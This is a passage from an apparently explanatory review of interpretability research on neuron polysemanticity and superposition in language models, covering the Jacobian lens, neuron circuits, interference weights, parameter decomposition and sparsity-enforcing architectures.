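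Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026 to take the later layers into account. A small change to the residual stream at layer *l* passes through all the layers above it and, through attention, also reaches later tokens. The Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each coordinate of the final residual stream changes in response to a small change in each coordinate at layer *l*. Averaging it over many prompts and positions gives one matrix per layer, `J_l`. For a neuron in that layer with output vector `w`, the reading is

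`token scores = W_U J_l w`

The highest-scoring tokens are those the neuron makes more likely. If later layers changed nothing, `J_l` would leave every vector unchanged, and the result would be the same as with the logit lens.

The formula only multiplies `w` by fixed matrices, so doubling the neuron's activation doubles every score, and flipping the activation's sign flips the sign of every score. Each pole of a neuron therefore has one fixed list of promoted tokens, whatever text activated the neuron.

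The "John" neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why the sign matters. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds a multiple of `−w`, which promotes "John", both on prompts about John the Ripper and on prompts about the fourth Gospel. Someone who applied the lens to `w` itself would conclude that the neuron suppresses "John", but it almost never does.

The lens reads concepts as single tokens, although many concepts take several, and its readings are noisy in early layers (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readings were most informative between about 38 and 92 percent of the way through the model. If the range is similar in Llama, layer 28 of its 32 is near the upper end. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions add a lot of noise to the average. Their improved version, the J++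 lens, groups similar activations, fits a separate Jacobian to each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings.

Averaging can also hide differences between contexts. If adding a vector promoted "John" in religious texts and "Peter" in Russian novels, the lens would show a blend of the two. Shone and Dunlap therefore also tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and moving their outputs to other layers.

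### Unrelated inputs with the same output

Shone and Dunlap found mixed contributions in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with neurons firing on many unrelated inputs, because a neuron has separate weights for reading and writing. Its input weights can respond to one direction in the residual stream for password crackers and another for the Gospels, and either can be enough to activate the neuron, but its output vector can still promote one word.

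Training may favor neurons that respond to two subjects requiring the same word, because they avoid the error of also promoting a wrong word. A neuron that promoted both "John" and "tariff" would cause this error whenever either word was right, and other neurons would have to cancel it.

A network could, however, handle the errors by using neurons in combination. Suppose one neuron adds `A + B` and another adds `A − B`, where `A` and `B` are the directions of two unrelated concepts. When both fire equally, `B` cancels and the result is `2A`. Each neuron's contribution mixes two concepts, and only the combination has a clear meaning. If MLP layers commonly worked like this, Shone and Dunlap should have found many more mixed contributions. Their result is evidence against this kind of superposition in what neurons write, at least for concepts the lens can identify.

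The 1 percent figure may be too low for several reasons. The first is that the lens uses single tokens, so a neuron that promotes "bank" for both rivers and loans appears to contribute one thing. That is a fair description close to the output, where the model chooses its next word. In the middle of the model, however, the two senses are different concepts if later layers depend on the distinction.

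An output-based count is also least reliable in early layers, because the J-lens is noisiest there. Gurnee and colleagues found the strongest signs of superposition in the first quarter of Pythia's layers, which suggests that polysemanticity is most common in early layers.

The result also depends on how often neurons fire. In a sample that follows ordinary text, a neuron that fires on one token in 100 contributes 1,000 times as many cases as one that fires on one token in 100,000. Neurons that store rare facts would hardly appear in such a sample, even though rare features are the ones that should share neurons under the superposition account. Even a 1 percent rate could involve many neurons. By Szatkowski and colleagues' count, Llama 3.1 8B needs about 221,000 neurons on each token. If the rate applied to all of them, about 2,200 would be adding two unrelated concepts on each token.

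### Whether this refutes polysemanticity

Polysemanticity is usually defined by the inputs that activate a neuron. Gurnee and colleagues define a polysemantic neuron as one that "activates for multiple unrelated features", and *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* refers to neurons that fire on unrelated concepts. The "John" neuron is polysemantic by these definitions, since password cracking and the New Testament have nothing in common besides "John". Shone and Dunlap propose a different test, which the neuron passes, but they haven't shown that it isn't polysemantic by the usual definitions.

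Their result refutes the common inference that a neuron with a confusing set of inputs must also have a confusing effect. The inference seemed reasonable partly because researchers usually judged neurons by the texts that activated them. When Bricken and colleagues had Claude predict which tokens a unit promotes, it did only a little better than chance for neurons, but it was working from descriptions of what activated them. Someone who knew that a neuron fires on password tools and Gospels would probably not guess that it promotes "John".

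The more useful definition depends on the purpose. We need to know what a model's neurons added if we want to explain why it wrote "John", but we need to know what makes a neuron fire if we want to use it as a detector. The "John" neuron would be a poor detector of either hacking or religion. Bricken and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to interpret both when a unit of analysis is active and what effects it has, and wanted the two interpretations to be consistent. The "John" neuron nearly meets this standard if we describe its input as "contexts in which the next word is John". But that description is circular unless it also predicts new cases, such as whether the neuron fires before "John Lennon".

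### Outputs in other layers

A neuron's vector could also take on several meanings after the neuron adds it to the residual stream, which carries it through all the later layers. If the vector represented one concept at layer 12 and another at layer 25, the neuron would contribute two concepts with a single vector. Shone and Dunlap set out to answer three objections to studying neurons, one of which was that representations change from layer to layer, as several earlier studies had suggested.

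Researchers found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. One can test this by taking the vector a neuron adds in one layer and adding it in another. If the vector that promotes "John" in layer 28 also promotes "John" when added in layer 18, the two layers use similar directions for the same concept.

The meaning of a direction can be expected to stay somewhat stable across layers, because each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing what is already there. A vector from layer 10 is still present at layer 20 unless something cancels it, and if layer 20 used an entirely different set of directions, it would misread everything the earlier layers had added. The stability is only approximate, since the logit lens does not work as well as the J-lens everywhere.

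### Facts spread over many neurons

The remaining objection was that models store facts across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirmed this, finding that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. They also found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, and that the model recalls the fact through several interpretable paths.

A model could spread a fact over many neurons in two ways. In the first, each neuron independently raises the score of the correct answer. Suppose 20 neurons each add 0.5, for a total of 10, and the best wrong answer scores 6. Switching off eight neurons produces a tie, and switching off a ninth makes the model wrong. No single neuron is essential, but each has a clear role. In the second, each neuron adds a mixture of unrelated concepts, and the answer emerges only when the unrelated parts cancel out. The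 fact is equally distributed in both cases, but a person can understand the neurons one at a time only in the first.

Shone and Dunlap's result supports the first arrangement, but how strongly depends on which neurons are used for comparison. On a question about the Gospels, many active neurons will be related to religion whether or not they help produce the answer. The support is therefore stronger if the neurons that affect the answer are more closely related to the fact than other neurons that are equally active on the same question.

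*Darkness Visible* used GPT-2 to test an earlier claim, based on the language model BERT, that particular "knowledge neurons" store particular facts. The neurons it examined turned out to be part of the model's routing machinery. This agrees with Shone and Dunlap that facts rarely depend on one neuron, but it also shows that a neuron can affect a factual answer without representing anything about the fact.

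### Circuits made of neurons

If models spread every concept over thousands of neurons, controlling even a simple behavior should take thousands of neurons. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used pairs of sentence beginnings, such as "The secretaries near the cars" and "The secretary near the cars", which require "have" and "has". They measured how much higher the model scored the correct verb than the incorrect one.

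To find the important neurons, the researchers compared each neuron's activation on the two sentences and estimated how much that difference affected the verb scores:

`attribution = (activation on original − activation on altered) × slope`

The slope is the change in the difference between the verb scores for a small change in the neuron's activation. They selected the neurons with the highest attributions on 300 training pairs and tested them on 40 new ones. To test a circuit, they kept its neurons as they were and set all others to their average activation. Its faithfulness is

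`(result with circuit − baseline) / (result with full model − baseline)`

where the baseline is the result with every neuron set to its average. If the full model prefers the correct verb by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.8 and the baseline by 0, the faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also did the reverse, setting the circuit's neurons to their averages and leaving the rest of the model alone. If the circuit is complete, the preference for the correct verb should then disappear.

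A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the behavior, and one of about 200, or about 0.04 percent of Llama's 459,000 neurons, gave nearly perfect results on both tests. The number of distinct neurons may be even smaller, because the researchers counted a neuron separately for each token on which it mattered. The circuit is "sparse" only in the sense that it contains few neurons.

These circuits were as small and accurate as circuits built from autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favored autoencoders for two reasons. First, researchers had usually represented neurons by the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, after the down matrix has mixed the activations together. Those coordinates have no privileged basis, and circuits built from them were about 100 times as large as circuits built from neuron activations. Second, researchers had estimated the slopes with integrated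 gradients, which averages them over several steps between the two activations and can be noisy in deep models. With that method, even neuron activations did somewhat worse than autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by switching to RelP, which treats each nonlinear part of the model as linear around the current input and calculates the slopes only once.

If anything, counting units this way favors the autoencoders. Whatever a dictionary fails to reconstruct goes into an error term, which the researchers allowed as a unit in the circuit. One such unit can represent a lot of uninterpreted activity, while neurons have no error term.

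Still, a small circuit does not show that its neurons are monosemantic. A neuron that detects plural subjects in these sentences might do something unrelated in a recipe, which the test would not detect. Setting the other neurons to their averages also keeps much of their general contribution, such as making the next word a verb, so the circuit explains only the choice between "have" and "has", not the whole prediction. Grammatical number is also an easy case, because it matters in almost every English sentence, and under the superposition account, frequent, important features should get their own neurons.

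Arora and colleagues also studied a task that requires more knowledge, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps, including one set that mapped the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering them. This is better evidence that neurons can represent specific content, though models also know about much rarer things than American states.

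### Concepts at different activation levels

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, finding that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept are consistently polysemantic. They studied Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT on labeled texts, such as positive and negative film reviews or news about sports, business, technology and world affairs. For each class, they ranked neurons by activation size and called the top 30 percent salient. They counted a neuron as polysemantic if it was salient for more than one class. In GPT-2, more than 60 percent of the salient neurons overlapped between positive and negative film reviews.

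This definition makes polysemanticity very easy to find. If salience were random, a neuron would have a 30 percent chance of being salient for any given class. Its chance of being salient for at least two classes would be 9 percent with two classes, 35 percent with four and 95 percent with 14, the number in one of the datasets. The overlap of more than 60 percent for film reviews is well above the 30 percent expected by chance, but it could come from neurons that don't mix unrelated concepts. A neuron that responded only to films would be salient for both positive and negative reviews, as would one that has large activations on all text.

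Haider and colleagues also use a different unit from most of the other studies. They define a neuron as one coordinate of a layer's hidden state, as Fereidouni and colleagues did, so there is again little reason to expect each unit to have one meaning. In Llama, the activations of these coordinates on texts of a single class roughly followed a bell curve, with an average kurtosis between 3.2 and 4.0. A unit that was silent on 95 percent of those texts would typically have a kurtosis of around 36, by the formula for rare features given earlier. The coordinates are therefore active to some degree on most texts, unlike the MLP neurons that Tigges and colleagues found they could mostly switch off. Cammarata's estimate that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job also concerns MLP neurons, so the results from Haider and colleagues do not directly contradict it.

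Different classes tended to produce different levels of activation in the same unit. One unit in Llama activated moderately on news about microchips and strongly on technology news with a business angle, such as subscription plans for wireless internet. Its low activations came from technology stories that touched on sports or world affairs, including one about genetically altered "marathon" mice. In GPT-2, the classes' activation levels overlapped heavily in early layers and began to separate around layers 5 and 6.

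Haider and colleagues used these levels to assign each concept a range of activations:

`range = [mean − τ × standard deviation, mean + τ × standard deviation]`

Suppose a unit averages 1.0 on sports texts and 2.0 on business texts, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for both. With τ at 1.5, the ranges are 0.55 to 1.45 and 1.55 to 2.45, and each includes about 87 percent of its own class. Someone who wants to remove the sports concept can suppress the unit when its activation falls in the sports range and leave it unchanged otherwise. If the averages were 1.0 and 1.3 instead, the sports range would also include about 68 percent of the business texts, and the method would have little advantage.

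In experiments on removing concepts, intervening only within the target concept's activation range reduced the damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points compared with suppressing the whole unit, and by up to 14 points in Llama. Some of that improvement is automatic, since an intervention that applies to fewer texts has fewer side effects. But the ranges must also carry information about the concepts, because otherwise the restriction would have weakened the effect on the target concept just as much.

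It is less clear that the model itself uses these ranges. A ReLU neuron that reads such a unit can easily respond to everything above a threshold, but it cannot respond to a middle range alone. That takes a combination such as

`ReLU(a − 1) − 2 ReLU(a − 2) + ReLU(a − 3)`

which is positive only when `a` is between 1 and 3. A model could learn such combinations, or it could distinguish the concepts more simply by reading several coordinates at once. In that case, the ranges would be a by-product of directions that do not line up with the coordinates. For example, if a technology direction and a business direction both have positive components along the same coordinate, technology news with a business angle will produce higher activations there than technology news alone, even though the model never reads that coordinate by itself.

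## Whether models also compute in superposition

A language model could store features in overlapping directions but still compute with neurons that each handle one feature. It could also compute in superposition, with each neuron helping to compute several unrelated features, so that an MLP layer computes more features than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues produced this behavior in their small network for absolute values, but researchers disagree about whether language models do the same. Both sides' theories assume feature sparsity, meaning that only a few of the possible features are present at once.

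### Why computing is harder than storing

Suppose a model has to detect French legal texts. It already represents "French" and "legal" as features, and a neuron can combine them with

`ReLU(a + b − 1)`

where `a` and `b` are the readings of the two features. The result is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Now suppose the text is French but not legal, and four other features are present, each of which overlaps with the "legal" direction by 0.1. The reading `b` is then 0.4 instead of 0, and the neuron outputs 0.4.

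If the model only had to read the "legal" feature, a threshold of 0.5 would remove this error. The combining neuron has no such margin, because the "French" reading has already brought it to its threshold. A more negative constant would suppress the error but would also weaken the response to real French legal texts. If the error remains, later layers use the false 0.4 as an input. If errors grew by half at each layer, an error of 0.05 would reach 0.57 after six layers.

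Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved how large the difference is. Merely representing *m* features can take as few as about log *m* neurons. Computing *m* features takes at least on the order of

`sqrt(m log m)` neurons and `m log m` parameters

for a broad class of problems, including logical operations on pairs of features. Leaving out constant factors and using logarithms to base 2, a million features need about 20 neurons for storage but about 4,500 neurons and 20 million parameters for computation. Computing is far more expensive than storing, but 4,500 neurons for a million features is still a great deal of sharing. Adler and Shavit also found a construction for pairwise logical operations that comes close to these limits.

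### Interference weights

Overlapping directions also create connections that no task requires. Suppose one feature marks recipes and should make the word "nutmeg" more likely, while another marks chess. Their directions have length one and overlap by 0.1. If the model gives "nutmeg" output weights of strength 3 along the recipe direction, recipes connect to "nutmeg" with strength 3, but chess also connects to it with strength 3 × 0.1, or 0.3. Researchers call such a connection an interference weight. It will appear among the useful ones in any list of the model's connections, even if researchers have identified both features perfectly.

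*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies the effect in the bottleneck network from *Toy Models of Superposition*. The network has 20 dimensions and 100 features, each present in 2 percent of inputs. Its task is to copy its input, so the only useful connections in the matrix `W^T W` are the 100 that link a feature to itself. The other 9,900 are unwanted, but they cannot all be zero because the 100 features share 20 dimensions. If every feature direction has length one, the typical (root-mean-square) size of the unwanted connections is at least 0.2.

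Under one definition, interference is the difference between a weight and its ideal value, so a weight of 0.9 that should be 1 contains interference of −0.1. Under the other, a weight counts as interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. When Olah and colleagues trained a second network from different random weights, the useful connections were positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. This matched a pattern Anthropic researchers had seen in their one-layer language model in 2023.

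Ignoring small weights could remove most of the interference in the copying network. The researchers therefore built a harder case, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated set of connections to reproduce. In that case, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off separated them. The researchers describe all of these results as preliminary.

### Interference in a trained transformer

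Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for the same effect in a model trained on real text and code. Their transformer has one layer, 1,024 ReLU neurons, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced the neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. Then they multiplied out the matrices between every pair of units, such as a token and a feature or a feature and an output word. This gave about 331 million "virtual weights", more than 100 times the number of parameters in the model.

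For example, when the model has read "ACETYLCHOLINE" as far as "IN", the correct next token is "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to an output token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse. The model combines scores from the direct path from the current token, the attention layer and the MLP layer. Each gives its highest score to a different wrong token, but "E" still scores well overall because it is the only token to which all three give a fairly high score.

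The researchers measured two properties of each virtual weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse:

`effectiveness = 1/2 × average over tokens of Var_p(a)`

Here `a` lists what the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, and the variance uses the model's own probabilities `p`. If a weight adds 1 to the score of a token with probability 0.5, the result is 0.125. If it adds 1 to the score of a token with probability 0.0001, the result is only about 0.00005. A large weight toward an implausible token therefore does almost nothing, and the "utions" weight was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Helpfulness is the average rise in loss from removing the weight, so it is negative for a harmful weight.

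A large share of the virtual weights was irrelevant. Removing the least effective 70 percent raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07, or roughly 2 percent. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent were helpful on average and 12.7 percent were dead. The remaining weights, about 40 percent, were harmful or made no difference on average, though some of these averages were too small to distinguish from zero. Harmful weights occurred at every size, but the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful.

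Removing interference still left a model too large for a person to read. The helpful weights alone outnumber the original parameters by about 50 to 1. An estimated 90 percent of the total helpfulness comes from 2.4 percent of the weights, but that is still about 8 million weights. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that the same model might have far fewer important connections between better units.

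This is good evidence that interference weights exist in trained language models. The "utions" weight runs directly from an input token to an output token, so it cannot be a by-product of a poor dictionary, but it also passes through no neurons. It exists because the model compresses 4,096 tokens into a residual stream of 256 dimensions. This compression is in storage, and the interference it causes can occur whether or not the neurons compute in superposition.

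### The case against superposition in MLP neurons

Linsefors, who has worked on toy models of computation in superposition, gives four reasons to expect compression in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons.

- Superposition everywhere would cause too much noise from interference.
- The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.
- Correcting the errors is probably not worth what it would cost.
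- A method for splitting a model's weights into parts found fewer working parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the need for compression is greater in the residual stream than in a single MLP layer. The model's MLP layers contain about 459,000 neurons, all of which write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. That is 112 neurons per dimension, and attention and the token embeddings also write to the stream. A single MLP layer has 14,336 neurons and reads from those 4,096 dimensions, so it has more room than its input. But it could still benefit from computing more features than it has neurons, such as 100,000.

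The arguments about noise and correction depend on how much error a model can tolerate and how efficiently it can remove that error. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) confirms that uncorrected errors can grow exponentially with depth, and shows that a layer can be designed to shrink them before the next computation. Its construction needs a correcting layer for every computing layer, which doubles the depth of the network. A real model that used half its layers for correction would lose a lot of capacity, though it might learn a more efficient method.

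Some evidence suggests that models correct errors. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-2 in which small changes to an activation vector barely affected the output, as though the model restored the original value. The experiments on days of the week in Llama showed similar regions of low sensitivity. Hänni and colleagues call the GPT-2 result weak evidence, and a model could also learn to ignore small changes for reasons unrelated to superposition.

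### Counting the parts of a model's weights

The count of working parts comes from Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. (Goodfire lists Linsefors among the study's authors.) Their approach, called parameter decomposition, splits a model's weights instead of its activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices:

`W = U_1 V_1^T + U_2 V_2^T + ... + Δ`

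Each term, or subcomponent, reads the input along one direction `V_c` and writes along one direction `U_c`. The remainder `Δ` is what the subcomponents don't capture, and training keeps it small. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can in principle find computation in superposition.

A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is on each token, from 0 to 1. Training pushes these values down so that few subcomponents count as necessary. It also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when the researchers weaken the unnecessary subcomponents in any combination. Removing them all at once would be a weaker test, because two subcomponents with opposite effects would cancel out, and both would look unnecessary even if removing only one would make the model fail. The earlier method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), tested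 random combinations. Braun and colleagues added an adversary that searches for the combinations that do the most damage.

The decomposed model had four layers, 67 million parameters, and 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, or 12,288 in total. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, 9,972 were "alive", and an average token needed 205 of those, about 2 percent. This measures how sparsely the model uses its weights, not how many neurons are active. The 9,972 include subcomponents in the attention layers, so the MLP layers have fewer. In the second layer, 848 subcomponents were alive and 386 of them belonged to attention, which leaves 462 for an MLP layer with 3,072 neurons.

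If that layer computed more features than it has neurons, one would expect more than 3,072 subcomponents. When Braun and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number alive stayed about the same, so the low count is not simply a result of the settings. A larger sparse autoencoder, by contrast, usually splits its features into narrower ones.

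However, the method may miss rare features, which matter most here. A subcomponent counts as alive only if its average importance exceeds one millionth, so one that is essential on only one token in two million would count as dead. A model this small may also have learned few rare facts.

The decomposition is also incomplete. The original model has a loss of 2.71. The loss is 2.94 with only the subcomponents of nonzero importance switched on, a level the original model reached after about 12 percent of its training. The subcomponents also failed under stronger attacks. The output's KL divergence from the original, a standard measure of difference, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination and 40 after 320 steps. Braun and colleagues argue that perfect resistance to such attacks is not necessarily desirable, but a gap this large leaves open whether the discarded parts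 are unused.

Even an accurate count would not show that neurons are monosemantic, since neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, if 460 subcomponents each affect 100 of the 3,072 neurons, the average neuron is affected by about 15 of them.

### A construction with shared neurons

Hänni and colleagues give the most detailed account of how a layer could compute in superposition. In the task they study, the layer must detect whether both features in each possible pair are present. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, and the obvious solution uses one neuron of the form `ReLU(a + b − 1)` for each pair.

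Their construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and adds a constant of −1, so the neuron is active when at least two features in its subset are present. The average of all the neurons connected to both feature A and feature B shows whether both are present. If they are, every one of these neurons is active and the average is at least 1. If A and C are present but B is not, only the neurons also connected to C are active. If these are one in 20, the average is 0.05, which is easy to distinguish from 1. Each neuron can therefore help detect many pairs, as long as few features are present at once.

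According to their analysis, if each input feature has its own coordinate, the number of neurons required grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. When the inputs are themselves in superposition, a deep network needs a width of about *m*^(2/3) for *m* features, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already makes all the pairs readable, so a researcher can detect a combination of features in a model's activations even if the model never uses it.

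These results hold for very large numbers of features and leave out factors that matter at smaller numbers. The proof for the simplest case uses on the order of `(ln m)^8 / ε^2` neurons, where `ε` is the permitted error. With a constant factor of 1 and an `ε` of 0.1, 1,000 features need about 500 million neurons, a thousand times as many as one neuron per pair. The construction uses fewer neurons than one per pair only above roughly 400,000 features. Proofs of this kind often use more neurons than necessary, so a trained network might need far fewer, but the result does not establish that sharing neurons reduces the number needed at the size of an actual MLP layer. Hänni and colleagues also assume that features are either on or off, and that only a few are on. They consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

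The construction is also hard to reconcile with what researchers have found in Llama. A neuron connected to 30 features helps detect 435 pairs, and its output vector would have to be a sum of the directions for all the pairs the model needs. If this kind of computation were common, Shone and Dunlap should have found mixed contributions in far more than 1 percent of cases.

### Storing more facts than neurons

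Linsefors also asks how a model without superposition in its neurons can store more facts than it has neurons. It can do this if facts share neurons. Suppose a model has 200 neurons for countries and 20 for relations such as "capital" and "currency". The neuron for France promotes everything French, including "Paris" and "euro", and the neuron for capitals promotes "Paris", "Rome" and other capitals. When both are active, both promote "Paris", and at most one promotes any other answer. These 220 neurons can answer up to 4,000 questions, and none of them has unrelated meanings. This fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent related concepts.

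Facts without such regular structure are harder to explain this way. A model cannot infer an obscure person's birthplace from general neurons unless some combination of them identifies that person. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed that shared neurons can store arbitrary facts very well. It sets the weights of a gated MLP layer directly, without training, so that the layer stores a chosen list of facts. For example, given the vector for "France", the layer's output has a higher dot product with the vector for "Paris" than with the vector for any other answer.

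The Hebbian memory they describe has random input weights, and its output weights are a sum with one term for each fact. Every neuron therefore contributes to many unrelated facts, and the layer produces the correct answer only by adding the neurons' outputs together. The facts interfere with each other, but this does little harm because the right answer only needs to score higher than the others, and because the layer looks up the fact in a single step, before errors can accumulate.

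Garcia and colleagues proved that this design needs on the order of *F* log *F* parameters to store *F* facts, which is the best possible rate. For a million facts, that is about 20 million parameters, ignoring constants. A gated neuron in a model with 4,096 dimensions has 12,288 parameters, so about 1,600 neurons would be enough, or about 600 facts per neuron. They cite earlier experiments in which language models stored facts at close to this rate.

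That efficiency rules out one neuron per fact, but it doesn't show that trained models use random mixtures. The limit applies to parameters, and a neuron with one broad meaning also has thousands of parameters to record what it promotes. A Hebbian layer's output couldn't be read one neuron at a time, so Shone and Dunlap's results are also evidence against this design, at least for facts common enough to appear in their tests.

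### Rare tasks and model size

The superposition account usually assumes that a model learns its rare features and then has to fit them into its representations. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied whether models learn rare features at all. They attribute much of the advantage of larger models to reduced interference between training updates, in which a step that improves common tasks undoes what the model had just learned about a rare one. This interference can occur whether or not the model's features overlap.

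Their simplest model has to learn 32 tasks with a shared layer of limited width. The best layer of width *N* keeps the *N* features with the highest utility:

`utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature`

Suppose one task makes up 20 percent of the data and another 0.25 percent, and that within each task the strength of the features declines as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The rare task's main feature has a utility of 0.0025. The common task's eighth feature has a utility of about 0.0031, and its ninth about 0.00247. A model therefore needs room for eight features of the common task before it keeps any of the rare task's.

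Width also helps a model retain what it learns. Once a model has learned the common tasks well, the updates from those tasks become small and no longer overwrite other features. To test this, the researchers withheld a rare task for many steps and then presented all the missed examples together, so its overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow models learned something from each batch but lost it before the next, while wide models retained enough for later batches to add to.

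Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two artificial tasks, comparison and modular addition. The tasks appeared at rates ranging from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned much rarer versions of the tasks, and their activations contained more of the features that the tasks require.

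The researchers measured how closely the updates from ordinary text aligned with the direction the comparison task needed, in the neurons most involved in that task. The cosine similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and about 0.0001 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter model. Unrelated vectors tend to be closer to perpendicular in larger spaces, so part of this difference would occur without any special organization. This tendency may be how greater width reduces the interference. The researchers did not test larger or heavily overtrained models, and they regard their explanation as complementary to others.

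The study weakens the inference that small models must pack rare features into shared neurons. In the two-feature calculation, sharing does almost no harm when features are rare, but the calculation compares finished solutions without testing whether training would find them. The small OLMo models often failed to learn the rare tasks. The 32-task model doesn't show whether superposition could have preserved those features, because the model is linear and sharing has no benefit without a nonlinear function.

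The results are consistent with the idea that larger models may use their extra neurons for features that smaller models never learned. Huang and colleagues measured whether the features for the added tasks were present, but not whether the neurons that computed them were also involved in unrelated computations.

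## Whether enforced sparsity produces single-concept neurons

Researchers can test whether sparsity makes neurons easier to interpret by forcing a network to be sparse and comparing its neurons with those of a similar network trained without the constraint. This is the nearest thing to a causal test of the link between sparsity and polysemanticity. Comparing existing models cannot isolate the effect of sparsity, because the models differ in many other ways. So far, researchers have restricted activations, weights and the choice of experts.

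### Softmax linear units

Anthropic tried this shortly before it published *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function in a transformer's MLP layers. The usual function, GELU, treats every neuron separately and is close to `x * sigmoid(1.7x)`. Its replacement makes the neurons compete:

`SoLU(x) = x * softmax(x)`

Softmax turns a layer's sums into positive shares that add up to 1. Each neuron's share is proportional to `e^x`, where `x` is its sum, so the largest sums get most of the total. Each neuron's activation is its sum multiplied by its share. In a layer of four neurons, a feature that produces the sums (4, 0, 0, 0) gives the first neuron a share of about 0.95 and an activation of 3.8. If the feature is spread over all four neurons as (2, 2, 2, 2), a vector of the same length, each share is 0.25 and each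 activation is 0.5. The feature loses about 5 percent of its strength when it has its own neuron and three quarters when it is spread out, so training should favor features that line up with single neurons. The resulting activation sparsity is approximate, because strong neurons suppress weak ones without setting them exactly to zero.

With this change alone, models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller. The researchers then added layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, after the activation function. This removed the performance loss in models with up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters.

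Raters examined 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model they came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron, reading about 20 texts in which it fired strongly, and counted it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest firings. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35 percent to about 60 percent. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33 to 42 percent, or from 20 neurons to 25, which could easily be chance.

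Normalization probably undid part of the effect. If SoLU shrinks a whole vector because its features are spread out, normalization enlarges it again. Elhage and colleagues suspected that superposition was returning through small activations. One of them sorted about 1,000 examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after normalization than before. The check was informal, and the sorter knew which examples came from before normalization and which from after.

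The raters saw only strong activations, taken before normalization, while later layers receive the normalized ones. The rise to 60 percent may therefore partly reflect where the model stores unrelated features rather than how many share a neuron. The researchers later became more pessimistic about their measure because a neuron can have one meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly. They thought this especially likely in models designed to have clear strong activations. Cammarata's 90 percent estimate also gives little weight to weak activations, though the models he audited were not designed to have clear strong ones.

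### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. The models started dense, and the share of nonzero weights fell gradually, usually over the first half of training, to as little as 1 in 1,000. A neuron with only a few connections cannot detect a concept that is spread over many coordinates of the residual stream, so training favors keeping each concept in few places.

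The researchers also limited activations, generally keeping only the strongest quarter at each point in the network. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but too much made it worse. The results are therefore due to both weight and activation sparsity, although the weights were much sparser.

To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the average loss at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86 percent. They trained an on-off switch for every node, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They fixed every switched-off node at its average activation over the training data. They then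 counted the circuit's connections, meaning the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

One task is to close a string in code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons in the first MLP layer turn the opening mark into two signals. One signal is positive for any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from there to the current token. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value a single one. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person could plausibly trace all of them.

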